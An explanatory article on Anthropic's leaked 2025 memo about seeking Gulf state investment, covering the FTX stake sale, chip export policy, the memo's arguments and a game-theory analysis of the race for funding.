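# Anthropic staff and the 2025 memo on taking Gulf state investment

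## What was Anthropic's position on Gulf money before July 2025?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. On 20 July 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees in a Slack memo that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, both Gulf monarchies. WIRED obtained the memo and published parts of it. The memo drew attention because Amodei had publicly argued that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI, and because Anthropic had reportedly turned away Saudi money in 2024.

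Anthropic is not known to have published a rule against Gulf shareholders before the memo. It reportedly refused Gulf money once, but one large Gulf purchase went ahead. Public arguments about chips and democracy did not quite settle the question of investors.

### Why a safety company needs so much money

Amodei, his sister Daniela and a handful of colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020 and started Anthropic soon after. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated purpose against the interests of shareholders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei's interviewer introduced the company as "mission-first" and then asked him how he would answer a cynic who thought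 the mission was marketing.

The journalist Kantrowitz writes in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that the founders planned to build leading language models, adopt safety practices that would pressure competitors to follow, and publish much of what they learned. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". The plan gives the company a reason to stay among the builders of the most capable models, since competitors have little reason to imitate a company that has fallen behind.

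Keeping AI models competitive is expensive. Amodei's early research contributed to scaling laws, the observation that AI models improve predictably as developers increase computing power, data and model size. GPT-3, the 2020 model whose development he led at OpenAI, cost tens of millions of dollars. According to Kantrowitz, Anthropic had raised nearly $20 billion by the summer of 2025, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google, and expected to lose about $3 billion that year. Its annualized revenue grew from $1.4 billion in March to nearly $4.5 billion in July, but this did not cover the cost of training and running the models. The company also had no consumer product as popular as ChatGPT, so business customers could switch to a competitor as soon as its models were better.

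Few investors can pay for this. Ravi Mhatre of the venture capital firm Lightspeed, who led Anthropic's $3.5 billion funding round in early 2025, told Kantrowitz that he used to write cheques of $5 million or $10 million. This time his firm wired $1 billion in a day. The sums have since grown beyond what ordinary venture capital firms can supply. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, took that figure from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used the same document to put the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

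### The Gulf funds

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund owned by a state. Gulf states built theirs from oil and gas income. These funds can invest very large sums and wait a long time for a return, which suits a company in Anthropic's situation. State ownership is awkward, though, because a government has a foreign policy and interests besides profit.

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Mubadala belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, the richest of the UAE's seven emirates. ATIC, an investment company linked to Mubadala, bought Anthropic shares in 2024.

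Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, because it wanted a vehicle dedicated to AI, and that MGX is now working towards more than $100 billion in assets. Mubadala helped set it up with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology conglomerate, according to The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX co-leads $30 billion funding round in AI startup Anthropic*. It is hard to regard MGX as an ordinary financial investor, because Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs both MGX and G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser.

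### The sale of FTX's shares in 2024

Anthropic's first known Gulf shareholder acquired its stake through the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX had paid $500 million for 13.56% of Anthropic in 2021. Later funding rounds diluted that stake to 7.84%, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Approves FTX Proposal to Sell Stake in Anthropic*.

Amodei told Kantrowitz that Bankman-Fried had seemed a good fit because he was bullish on AI and interested in safety, but had raised enough red flags that Anthropic kept him off the board and gave him non-voting shares. Amodei was speaking after Bankman-Fried's conviction for fraud, so hindsight may have affected his account. Still, years before the memo, Anthropic had taken a large sum from a man its chief executive had doubts about, and had dealt with those doubts by withholding control.

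FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and its Anthropic shares became one of the most valuable assets that might be sold to repay its creditors. On 22 February 2024 the bankruptcy judge, John Dorsey, allowed the estate to sell them. Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024) valued the stake at more than $1 billion, based on recent Anthropic valuations of $15 billion or $18.4 billion. The investment bank Perella Weinberg handled the sale, and several sovereign wealth funds were reportedly interested.

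A month later, on 22 March, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer for FTX's stake in the company. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake*, Dario and Daniela Amodei had told the bankers not to sell to the Saudis, mainly because of national security. The article also mentioned Saudi Arabia's relations with China and its human rights record, including the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* likewise gave national security as the reason. Both articles retell CNBC's report, so they do not confirm each other, and CNBC relied on unnamed sources.

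The founders did not try to keep out other countries, and Mubadala was still in the running. On the same day as CNBC's report, the FTX estate told the court who the buyers were. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* has the numbers:

- The estate was selling 29.5 million shares, two-thirds of its holding, to 24 buyers for $884 million, or about $30 a share.
- The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company of Abu Dhabi, with 16.6 million shares for $500 million.
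- The trading firm Jane Street was taking 3.3 million shares for $100 million.

Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* linked ATIC to Mubadala, and through Mubadala to the Abu Dhabi government. Objections were due by 1 April.

ATIC bought 56% of the shares in this sale, which covered two-thirds of FTX's holding. That gave it about 37% of FTX's original stake, or very roughly 3% of Anthropic if the 7.84% figure still held. People sometimes say Abu Dhabi bought most of FTX's stake, which is a slight overstatement. ATIC paid about as much for its part as FTX had paid for the whole stake.

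CryptoSlate identifies the shares ATIC bought as class B shares without voting rights, which fits Amodei's account of what he gave Bankman-Fried. ATIC therefore got a stake in Anthropic but no formal say in how the company was run.

### How far could Anthropic choose?

The proceeds of this sale went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic, and the bankers worked for the FTX estate, which had reason to seek the best price. It would therefore be unfair to say that Anthropic sought Abu Dhabi's $500 million in 2024.

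The Decoder says the founders took no part in running the sale but could reject potential investors. CryptoSlate says they had a right to "vet" buyers, which may be the same right or a weaker one. If the Saudi story is true, the founders used this right and the bankers seem to have listened, so the founders could probably have tried to stop ATIC too. It is not publicly known whether they looked closely at ATIC and accepted it or just let it through.

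The reasons reported in the press also do not easily explain why the founders treated Saudi Arabia differently from Abu Dhabi. The UAE is also a monarchy, and it raised concerns about China too. In January 2024 the chairman of a congressional committee on China asked the US Commerce Department to examine G42 over its ties to Chinese companies. The founders may have had better reasons than those CNBC reported. On the public evidence, the refusal looks like a judgement about one country at one moment, and the 2024 episode is weak evidence that Anthropic had a general ban on Gulf money and later dropped it.

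CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks, can also block a purchase. CryptoSlate suggested the committee might step in because state-backed buyers were interested.

UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives* describes MGX's February 2026 investment in Anthropic as building on an earlier one from 2024. The earlier investment could be the ATIC shares, if they passed from one Abu Dhabi entity to another, or a separate purchase.

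### Democracies, chips and data centres

Amodei set out his political view in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Most of the essay is hopeful about what AI could do for health and prosperity, but Amodei is much less sure about peace and government. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy as he expects it to favour medicine, and says it is likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, both tools of autocrats. He writes that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate". He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives so that they can set the terms on which it enters the world.

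Amodei's best guess at how to get there is an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up its own systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority while offering a share of the benefits to a growing number of countries in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

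Amodei does not name the UAE or Qatar in this part of the essay. They plainly could not belong to a coalition of democracies. As security partners of the United States, they could be candidates for the wider circle, but they would have to support democracy, which is a strange thing to ask of a ruling family. He writes there about chips, scale and military strength, not about who may own shares in the companies that build AI, so he could still argue in the memo that selling shares to a Gulf state is different from handing it part of the supply chain. Still, someone who read the essay in 2024 could fairly have expected him to keep autocratic governments at a distance.

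Anthropic's lobbying followed the essay's logic fairly closely. Amodei called for controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which brought him into open conflict with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia. Huang said Amodei thought AI was so scary "that only they should do it", meaning Anthropic. Amodei told Kantrowitz this was an outrageous lie.

The same policy came to cover the Gulf through the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced American chips most of them could import. The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were in the middle tier, which had a cap. Anthropic publicly backed the rule in April 2025 and asked the government to tighten parts of it. In the memo, Amodei also treats opposition to large AI training centres in the Middle East as an existing company position.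 The worry is that a government with tens of thousands of chips on its soil can seize them, or use the threat of seizure as leverage, whatever the contracts say.

### The first half of 2025

American policy was meanwhile becoming more open to Gulf investment in AI. At the White House on 21 January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion over four years on data centres in the United States for OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor. Abu Dhabi's MGX was one of the four initial equity investors, along with SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI.

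Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in mid-May. On 13 May, the day he landed in Riyadh, his Commerce Department announced it was scrapping the diffusion rule. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus that G42 would build. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Within a week, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on that campus. The White House supported the project, which was the kind Anthropic had been arguing against.

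By July Anthropic was raising money again. Shortly after the memo leaked, Kantrowitz reported that the company was in talks to raise up to $5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, more than twice its valuation earlier in the year. The possible investors included Gulf states that, he wrote, Anthropic "once seemed eager to steer clear of". He thought the company, having raised nearly $20 billion from Google, Amazon and venture capital firms, was running out of investors who could provide larger sums.

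## What did the memo say, and which objections did it answer?

Amodei posted the memo on Slack, a workplace chat program, on a Sunday. Someone whose identity is not publicly known passed it to WIRED, which published excerpts within days. Oladimeji (2025) quoted them by 23 July in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*, and Kurko (2025) followed a day later in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*.

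Nobody is known to have published the full memo. The public part consists of roughly twenty quoted sentences and fragments, connected by a reporter's paraphrase. Other outlets have mostly repeated this material, so their articles do not confirm one another, and some are careless. Kurko, for example, describes the 2024 share sale as a buyout of Anthropic's stake in FTX, but FTX owned part of Anthropic. Only the quoted words are good evidence of what Amodei wrote, and even those appear without their original context.

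Two of the memo's section headings are public, "Erosion of Standards" and "Comms Headaches". Both are drawbacks, so Amodei seems to have gone through the drawbacks of Gulf money one at a time. The memo may have had other headings, and their order is uncertain.

### The case for the money

Amodei argued for taking the money because the Middle East has a "truly giant amount of capital", which he put at "easily $100B or more". Without access to that capital, he argued, it is "substantially harder" for a company to stay on the frontier, meaning among the builders of the most capable models.

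He gave $100 billion as an estimate of what the region had available to invest, not as a target. Anthropic was then in talks to raise up to $5 billion. The $100 billion was about five times everything the company had raised since its founding, which helps explain why he thought seeking investment there was worth the drawbacks.

Amodei wrote that keeping up without Gulf money would be "harder", not that Anthropic couldn't do it. The published passages don't estimate how much money the company needed, how much other investors could supply, or how far behind it would fall. The argument also begins with "If we want to stay on the frontier", and Amodei does not defend that goal. Most employees had presumably accepted it when they joined, but these lines offered little to persuade anyone who had come to doubt it.

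### Enriching dictators

If a state's fund owns shares in Anthropic, the state profits when the company becomes more valuable. Anthropic's success would therefore make autocratic governments richer.

Amodei granted this and used the word "dictators" himself. It became the most quoted word in the memo, although the full sentence is not public and outlets report its wording differently. Benzinga's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Not 'Thrilled' About It* says he acknowledged that the investments would likely enrich dictators. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) uses the verb "boost". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* puts "enrich dictators" in quotation marks, though this may not be his exact wording.

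Amodei called enriching Gulf governments "a real downside" and said he was "not thrilled about it", but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He mostly accepted the downside rather than rebutting the objection. He did not argue that the governments were better than their reputation, or that the sums would be too small to matter to them. The principle he rejected was also very demanding. An employee could agree that some bad people will always profit from a successful company and still not want a government of this kind among its owners.

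### Leverage and the AI supply chain

Large investors in private companies often ask for voting rights, a board seat or regular access to confidential information. A government could use any of these to influence how Anthropic builds its models or who gets to use them.

Amodei answered by distinguishing the company's shares from what he called the AI "supply chain", the chips and data centres needed to train and run frontier models. He expected that AI would probably be the most powerful technology in the world. An authoritarian government that held the supply chain could use it "to gain military dominance or to gain leverage over democratic countries", as quoted by The American Bazaar, so Anthropic opposed large training centres in the Gulf. An investment that buys only a share of the profits does not give the investor chips or models, so Anthropic would seek only "narrowly scoped, purely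 financial investment" from Gulf countries.

On this view, Anthropic could take the money and keep its policy on data centres. Amodei had handled FTX's investment in a similar way. But the published passages do not specify which rights a purely financial investor would have to give up. Non-voting shares would be the obvious way to limit those rights, but a fund that holds them can still receive confidential financial reports, for example.

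### Soft power

Amodei then conceded that contracts might not be enough. Anthropic would need more money later, and a fund that had invested once might invest again. The "implicit promise" of further investment could give investors "some soft power" and make it "a bit harder to resist these things in the future".

Nobody has to make a threat for this to work. Suppose Anthropic is about to publish a paper in favour of tighter limits on chip exports to the Gulf, and expects to ask a Gulf fund for several billion dollars in the spring. The fund has no vote and has not asked for anything, but the company has a reason to soften the paper or to publish it later. (The example is hypothetical.)

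Amodei also said he was worried that the largest possible investments "might be difficult without agreeing to some of these other things". The passage that would explain the phrase is missing, so it is not quite clear what he meant. Given the rest of the memo, he most likely meant data centres in the region. If so, he expected some investors to want what Anthropic had been lobbying against.

He proposed "to see how much we can get without agreeing to these things", which he thought was probably still many billions, and "then hold firm if they ask". This would at least give the negotiators a clear instruction. But it works less well against the quiet influence he had just described, where nobody asks for anything, than against open requests, and it relies on people who need the money being willing to refuse it.

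This is the most candid passage in the published text. If the chief executive had only wanted to reassure his staff, he could have called the investment "purely financial" and said no more, and most readers would not have noticed the omission.

### "Erosion of Standards"

In the memo, Amodei addressed the concern that AI companies were gradually giving way to Gulf governments and that Anthropic was about to join them. He described "a race to the bottom", in which companies gain a lot by "getting deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". Each company that accepts Gulf money or builds there gains an advantage, so the others feel they have to follow. This dynamic is the opposite of the "race to the top" that Anthropic was supposed to start.

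A government can stop a race like this by banning everyone from taking part. Amodei wrote that, "having failed to prevent that dynamic at the collective level", Anthropic was "now stuck with it as an individual company". Tangermann, in *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic*, reads this as accusing the United States of failing. But the subject of "having failed" appears to be "we", so Amodei was probably admitting that Anthropic's side had lost the argument. He may have had the scrapped diffusion rule in mind.

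Amodei described other companies rather sharply, writing in the passage in Oladimeji's article that their "median position" appeared to be that "outsourcing our largest 5GW training runs to UAE/Saudi is fine". He put the quotation marks around this position himself to sum up an attitude, and did not attribute the words to any company. Five gigawatts was also the planned size of the Abu Dhabi campus that OpenAI had joined, so employees could easily have guessed whom he meant.

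Amodei wrote that Anthropic was at "a significant disadvantage" and had to make up some of the difference "while remaining less objectionable" than other AI companies. Taking Gulf money but refusing to train models in the Gulf is less objectionable than taking the money and training there too, but it goes further than anything Anthropic was known to have sought before. Amodei did not claim that the company had kept its old standard intact, writing, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are."

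### "Comms Headaches"

Amodei expected people to call the company hypocritical. The author of *Machines of Loving Grace* was now proposing to sell shares to monarchies.

The heading treats this mainly as a communications problem. In the best-known line under it, Amodei complained that people were "always looking for hypocrisy, while also being very stupid", and therefore understood the real issues poorly. Tangermann says he meant the media, while The Intercept says he meant commentators. He was writing for colleagues and probably wouldn't have used the same words in a press release.

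The memo's more serious answer to the charge of hypocrisy is its point about collective failure. A company can argue for a rule that binds everyone, lose, and then decide not to be the only one following it. A business that campaigns for a carbon tax is not obviously hypocritical if it burns gas after the tax fails. This reasoning fits data centres better than selling shares, because Anthropic's known lobbying had not been about shareholders.

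### Selling Claude in the Gulf

Anthropic was also interested in "serving the region commercially", meaning selling access to its models there. Amodei saw no trade-off in this, unlike in the investment, and called it "pure positive", with possible benefits for health and economic development.

He attached two conditions, which Tangermann quotes. Anthropic must not build data centres in the region, and it must enforce its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with Claude. Without that policy, it would be hard to call the trade purely positive, since a state customer might want an AI model for censorship or monitoring dissidents as well as for running hospitals. The published passages do not cover how Anthropic would detect such use, or whether it was willing to sell to Gulf security services.

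### The limits and the gaps

Put together, the published passages set four limits:

- Gulf investment would be narrow in scope and purely financial.
- Anthropic would refuse if investors asked for more than that.
- It would not build data centres in the region.
- It would enforce its usage policy on customers there.

Amodei gave the data-centre and usage-policy limits as conditions for selling services, not as promises about the investment. But staff could reasonably have read the data-centre limit as applying to the whole plan, because Anthropic already opposed large training centres in the Gulf and the supply-chain argument would make little sense if the company then built one there.

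It is unclear from the published text whether Anthropic would seek Saudi investment. Amodei named the UAE and Qatar as places where Anthropic would look for money, and mentioned Saudi Arabia only in a remark about where other companies were willing to train models. But he also used the phrase "Gulf countries", which would include Saudi Arabia. The founders had reportedly kept Saudi buyers out of the FTX sale sixteen months earlier, and employees could not have told from these passages whether that refusal still stood.

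The published text of the memo sets no cap on the sum. "See how much we can get" suggests that Anthropic would take as much as it could on acceptable terms. A cap might have limited the investors' soft power, because a company can more easily offend an investor whose money it could replace. Its absence is a little surprising, since Amodei was most worried about the largest investments.

Amodei also does not say who would check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose directors for its board, might have been suited to the job. In the published passages, he does not give the trust a role, offer to show staff the terms of a deal, or say what would happen if an investor's demands changed after the money had arrived. Any plans he had for this could be in the unpublished part of the memo or in another document.

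The data-centre limit also has a gap, though a smaller one, because "We don't build data centers there" does not clearly rule out renting computing power in another company's building.

### Had employees raised these objections?

The memo may have been a reply to worried employees, with each heading standing for a complaint, but nothing in the published text confirms this. Amodei does not mention an employee's question or an earlier discussion there. He could have thought of all these objections himself, since they are fairly obvious, especially to someone who had written *Machines of Loving Grace*.

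Amodei's work habits are consistent with either explanation. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he has a Slack channel where he answers employees' questions and posts his thoughts about the company. Every two weeks he speaks to staff for about an hour from a three- or four-page document, on subjects including geopolitics. He says he tries to be "unfiltered" with employees and to admit problems, which helps explain the memo's tone. But he was describing his routine in February 2026, seven months after the memo, and it is not known whether the memo appeared in that channel.

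The memo's wording only faintly hints at whether employees had raised these objections. "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is in quotation marks, which may mean that someone had said it, but people also put quotation marks around a view they have made up in order to reject it. The worry about hypocrisy was largely about outsiders, who had not yet heard of the plan, so Amodei was probably anticipating that objection. He wrote "I actually am worried" about soft power, so that concern was his own, whether or not an employee had raised it first.

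Amodei evidently thought he owed staff a fairly long explanation, though he does not seem to have been asking for their permission. According to The American Bazaar, he ended the memo by admitting that the decision "has downsides, but we believe it's the right one overall". The decision sounds settled, although the company may have debated it earlier.

### What Anthropic said in public

After the leak, an Anthropic spokesperson emailed a statement to Benzinga, which added it to an already published article. "We believe fundamentally in sharing the benefits of AI," the spokesperson said, adding that the company served the Middle East and other regions commercially, in line with its usage policy.

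The quoted statement is only about selling services, the part of the plan that Amodei thought had no drawbacks. It does not mention investment, dictators or soft power, and it neither confirms nor disputes the text of the memo. Benzinga may have printed only part of what it received. When The Intercept quoted the memo again in a June 2026 article about Abu Dhabi's stake in Anthropic, the company declined to comment.

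## How did outsiders receive the memo, and do its arguments hold?

Early reactions were mostly unfriendly. Tangermann, writing for the technology site Futurism, took the memo as a sign that Anthropic had put money before its conscience. Kurko was milder, calling the plan an about-face but saying the dilemma behind it might be unavoidable. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) explained the plan without passing moral judgement, which seems to be about as friendly as the early coverage got. In his newsletter of 27 July, he described a race for capital in which Amodei had to keep up if others would take the money.

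Gulf business reporters looked at the relationship from the investor's side. When MGX bought into Anthropic in February 2026, EnterpriseAM wrote that the fund now had a "massive advantage" because it backed OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic at a time when investing in one of them often looked like taking sides.

### What had Anthropic reversed?

Journalists agreed that Anthropic had changed its position, but they disagreed about what that position had been. Evans wrote that Amodei had ruled out money from the Gulf monarchies on human rights grounds. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) gives the grounds as national security and morality. Benzinga described a stance against money from authoritarian nations in general. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) merely called Middle Eastern sovereign wealth a source the company had "previously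 ignored".

GZERO Media's *Oil money meets AI*, written when news of the FTX share sale broke, mentions only that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund over national security. Later writers seem to have treated this one refusal as a rule covering the whole region. So the simplest charge of hypocrisy, that Anthropic broke its own rule, is weak.

A better version of the criticism compares the memo with what Amodei had already published. The Decoder, Kurko and Oladimeji all did this, and the first two quoted his line that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. That line is a reason to be wary of autocratic shareholders, though it sets no rule about them. Whether Amodei can hold that view and also support taking Gulf investment depends on the arguments in the memo.

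### Seeking a ban, then joining in

Amodei's main reply to the charge was that Anthropic had tried and failed to prevent the race for Gulf money and favour across the industry, and now had to accept it as one company among several. A simple game-theory model shows when this reasoning works.

Suppose Anthropic and one rival each decide whether to take Gulf money. If only one of them takes it, that company gains 3 points by pulling ahead and the other loses 3 by falling behind. If both take it, neither gains on the other. Taking the money also costs the taker 2 points whatever the rival does, for the downsides that Amodei conceded, such as enriching dictators. The numbers are invented, and they include whatever a company cares about morally as well as commercially. Anthropic's score comes first in each cell:

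| | Rival refuses | Rival takes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| Anthropic takes | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the rival refuses, Anthropic scores 1 by taking the money and 0 by refusing. If the rival takes it, Anthropic scores −2 by taking it too and −3 by refusing. Taking the money is better for Anthropic either way, and the same is true for the rival, so both take it and score −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would score if both refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a ban would solve it by making both refuse. A company in this position can lobby for the ban, lose, and take the money without contradicting itself, because the same preferences explain both actions.

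Let *a* be the competitive advantage of taking the money and *c* the downside. Taking the money changes Anthropic's score by *a* − *c*, whatever the rival does. A ban is worth having if *c* is above zero, and taking the money without a ban makes sense if *c* is below *a*. If *c* were 4 instead of 2, Anthropic would do better to refuse even when its rival accepted, scoring −3 rather than −4.

Taking Gulf money is justified only if its value to the company outweighs the harm it does, so the failure of a ban is not enough to justify it. A critic who thinks the harm is very large can agree that Amodei was consistent and still think he was wrong.

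In this game Anthropic would take the money even if its rival refused, but Amodei's phrase "stuck with it" suggests that Anthropic would have stayed out if others had. The game fits that phrase better if pulling ahead is worth only 1 point to Anthropic, while falling behind still loses it 3. Taking the money alone would then score 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the 0 for refusing along with its rival. Anthropic would therefore take the money only once its rival had. This is probably closer to what Amodei meant, and it fits Evans's reading. By July 2025 there was little doubt about the rival's choice, since OpenAI already had MGX as a partner in Stargate.

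#### How much would refusing have cost?

Amodei gave some evidence on this himself in an interview on Kantrowitz's podcast, released ten days after he posted the memo (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Kantrowitz asked whether Anthropic was the company with the right idea but the wrong resources. Amodei replied that its data centres would be roughly similar in size to its competitors', and that a company with $20 billion could basically compete with one that had $100 billion because of the quality of its staff.

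If that is right, falling behind rivals in funding hurts Anthropic less than the memo implied. But the two statements don't flatly contradict each other, since Amodei had written only that keeping up would be "harder". He also had customers and investors to reassure when he spoke in public. And a company that gets more out of each dollar than its rivals would also get more out of Gulf investment.

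In the same interview, Amodei described a case in which Anthropic declined to copy a competitor. When Meta was trying to hire AI researchers with enormous pay offers, he said, he told staff on Slack that Anthropic would not abandon its pay rules to match individual offers. He also said Anthropic had lost far fewer people than other companies. He evidently doesn't think Anthropic must do whatever its rivals do. He could answer that researchers, unlike chip suppliers, may accept less money to work on a mission they believe in.

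Some AI safety writers would reject the payoffs altogether. They argue that Anthropic has sped up AI development after leading early supporters to expect that it would not, and they do not accept that having Anthropic at the frontier makes the world safer. For them, falling behind would be a commercial loss with no moral weight, so avoiding it cannot justify the harm of enriching autocrats. Amodei's argument would not persuade these critics because they don't share its goal of keeping Anthropic at the frontier.

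#### What the game leaves out

The game has only two players, and they play once. In reality, each company that takes Gulf money makes the practice more normal, which makes it easier for the next company to do the same and harder for campaigners to get a rule passed.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a later rule could still bring everyone back to 0, and that the chance of this is 10% if Anthropic takes the money. Anthropic's expected score is then 0.9 × −2 = −1.8. If it refuses while its rival accepts, it scores −3 unless the rule arrives. Refusing is therefore better only if Anthropic's example raises the chance of the rule from 10% to more than 40%, since 0.6 × −3 is also −1.8. It seems unlikely that one company's example would have that much effect, especially in a year when the American government was promoting technology deals with the Gulf. Amodei's argument holds with these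 numbers, but it would fail if Anthropic were very influential.

Amodei's "race to the top" theory assumes that competitors copy Anthropic's good practices. If they do, they should also find it easier to justify practices that Anthropic once seemed to avoid but has since adopted. Amodei therefore cannot easily claim that the company's good examples influence competitors a lot and its concessions hardly at all.

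There is a little evidence of this effect. In Kantrowitz's profile *The Making of Dario Amodei* (Big Technology, 2025), an OpenAI spokesperson answered Amodei's criticisms by saying that OpenAI's decisions on partnerships, model releases and funding had become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic". The spokesperson didn't mention the Gulf, and OpenAI had worked with MGX without needing Anthropic's example. But the remark shows how a competitor can use Anthropic's conduct to defend its own.

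Most of the damage had probably happened already. EnterpriseAM notes that MGX had backed OpenAI and xAI before it backed Anthropic, and by June 2026 it owned stakes in all three, according to Semafor. This is roughly the bottom right-hand cell of the table, where every company takes on the harm and none gains a lead over the others from that investor. Amodei told Kantrowitz that he had long avoided *Game of Thrones* because its characters create a situation that leaves everyone worse off, a description that also fits that cell.

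The argument also doesn't fit well with Anthropic's known lobbying, which was about chips and data centres, not shareholders. If losing a campaign were enough to justify joining in, it would also justify training models in the Gulf, which Amodei refused to do. He can avoid this conclusion only if data centres there do much more harm than Gulf shareholders, so that *c* is above *a* for the data centres and below *a* for the shares.

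### Shares, chips and data centres

Tangermann thought Amodei was trying to "twist the narrative" by separating Gulf money from Gulf infrastructure, but did not explain what was wrong with the distinction. It seems basically sound. If Abu Dhabi fell out with Anthropic, it could seize a data centre on its territory, but owning shares in the company would not give it the hardware to train a model.

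One objection is that money can turn into chips. A profit on Anthropic shares could help pay for projects like G42's 5-gigawatt campus.

But the Gulf states already had plenty of money. They needed American permission to import the chips, and they got it. Phenomenal World (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department licensed Saudi Arabia to acquire up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips shortly before Thanksgiving, and that G42 received permission to import 500,000 of the older H100 chips a year. This supports Amodei's distinction, because an import licence adds far more to a rich government's power to build data centres than a profit on shares does.

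The licences also make Anthropic's refusal less effective, because the chips can reach the region without its help and it cannot stop the build-out. Amodei's distinction is therefore better as an account of what the company is responsible for than as a plan for keeping AI infrastructure away from autocracies.

Taking Gulf investment is harder to separate from using Gulf data centres when seen from the investor's side. According to Phenomenal World, Gulf states supplied American technology companies with credit and equity for two decades and are now beginning to host parts of the industry's infrastructure as well. The Baker Institute (2026) likewise describes a region whose natural resources, and the capital they generate, are making it a centre of both AI infrastructure and AI investment. An investor with data centres to fill has a reason to want the companies it owns to use them, so the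 distinction depends heavily on Anthropic's ability to refuse such requests.

The Intercept raises a separate worry about surveillance. Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman of MGX and G42, also runs Emirati intelligence, and journalists and researchers have linked him to the hacking and monitoring of dissidents. In 2019, for example, the *New York Times* exposed the messaging app ToTok as a tool of Emirati government surveillance. Bill Marczak of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later tied the app to Tahnoon and G42.

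The Intercept also examined internet records and found that G42 and MGX had both configured their systems to let staff use Anthropic's tools. The records don't show whether or how staff used them. Customers can buy access to Claude without owning Anthropic shares, so turning away MGX's investment would not by itself have removed the risk that Emirati agencies would use Claude to watch dissidents. That risk would come from selling services in the region, which Amodei called "pure positive", and the safeguard against it is the usage policy.

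### Can a company take the money and still refuse later?

Amodei planned to take whatever investment he could get on acceptable terms and "hold firm" if investors asked for more. Kurko doubted that Anthropic could keep to such standards without falling behind its competitors.

The plan works as long as refusing a demand does less harm than granting it. Refusing has an expected cost of *p* × *V*, where *p* is the chance that Anthropic loses the investor's next contribution and *V* is how much more that contribution is worth than what the company could raise elsewhere. The company should refuse if granting the demand would do more harm than that, so its independence depends mostly on having other investors.

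Bankman-Fried's investment is only a partly reassuring precedent. Anthropic gave him non-voting shares and no board seat, which showed that it could take a large sum without giving up formal control. But FTX soon went bankrupt, so the episode is little evidence of how Anthropic behaves towards an investor who may have billions more to offer.

When Amodei wrote the memo, *V* was probably high, since Anthropic seemed to be running out of larger investors. By mid-2026 the evidence was more mixed. The Intercept judged that Abu Dhabi's stake was probably small and its influence limited, because MGX had bought in at a late stage. That is a reasonable guess about formal influence, but soft power depends more on the next investment than on the size of the existing stake. Semafor put Anthropic's spending on computing at at least $1.25 billion a month, and quoted an investor who called its position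 "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt. A company in that position has good reason to stay on friendly terms with anyone who can invest a very large sum.

But EnterpriseAM's enthusiasm suggests that MGX, too, gained considerable standing from owning part of every leading lab it could. A fund with that ambition would be reluctant to walk away from Anthropic over a research paper or a lobbying position. As its valuation rose, Anthropic could more credibly tell an investor to take the shares on offer or leave them.

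This argument is in tension with the one about competition. The more Anthropic needs Gulf money, the stronger its reason to accept the downsides of taking it, but the harder it will be to refuse the investors' demands afterwards. Amodei's case therefore requires the money to be useful but not indispensable. His wording, "substantially harder", is consistent with that, although his worry about the very largest investments suggests he was not sure the company would avoid becoming dependent on the money.

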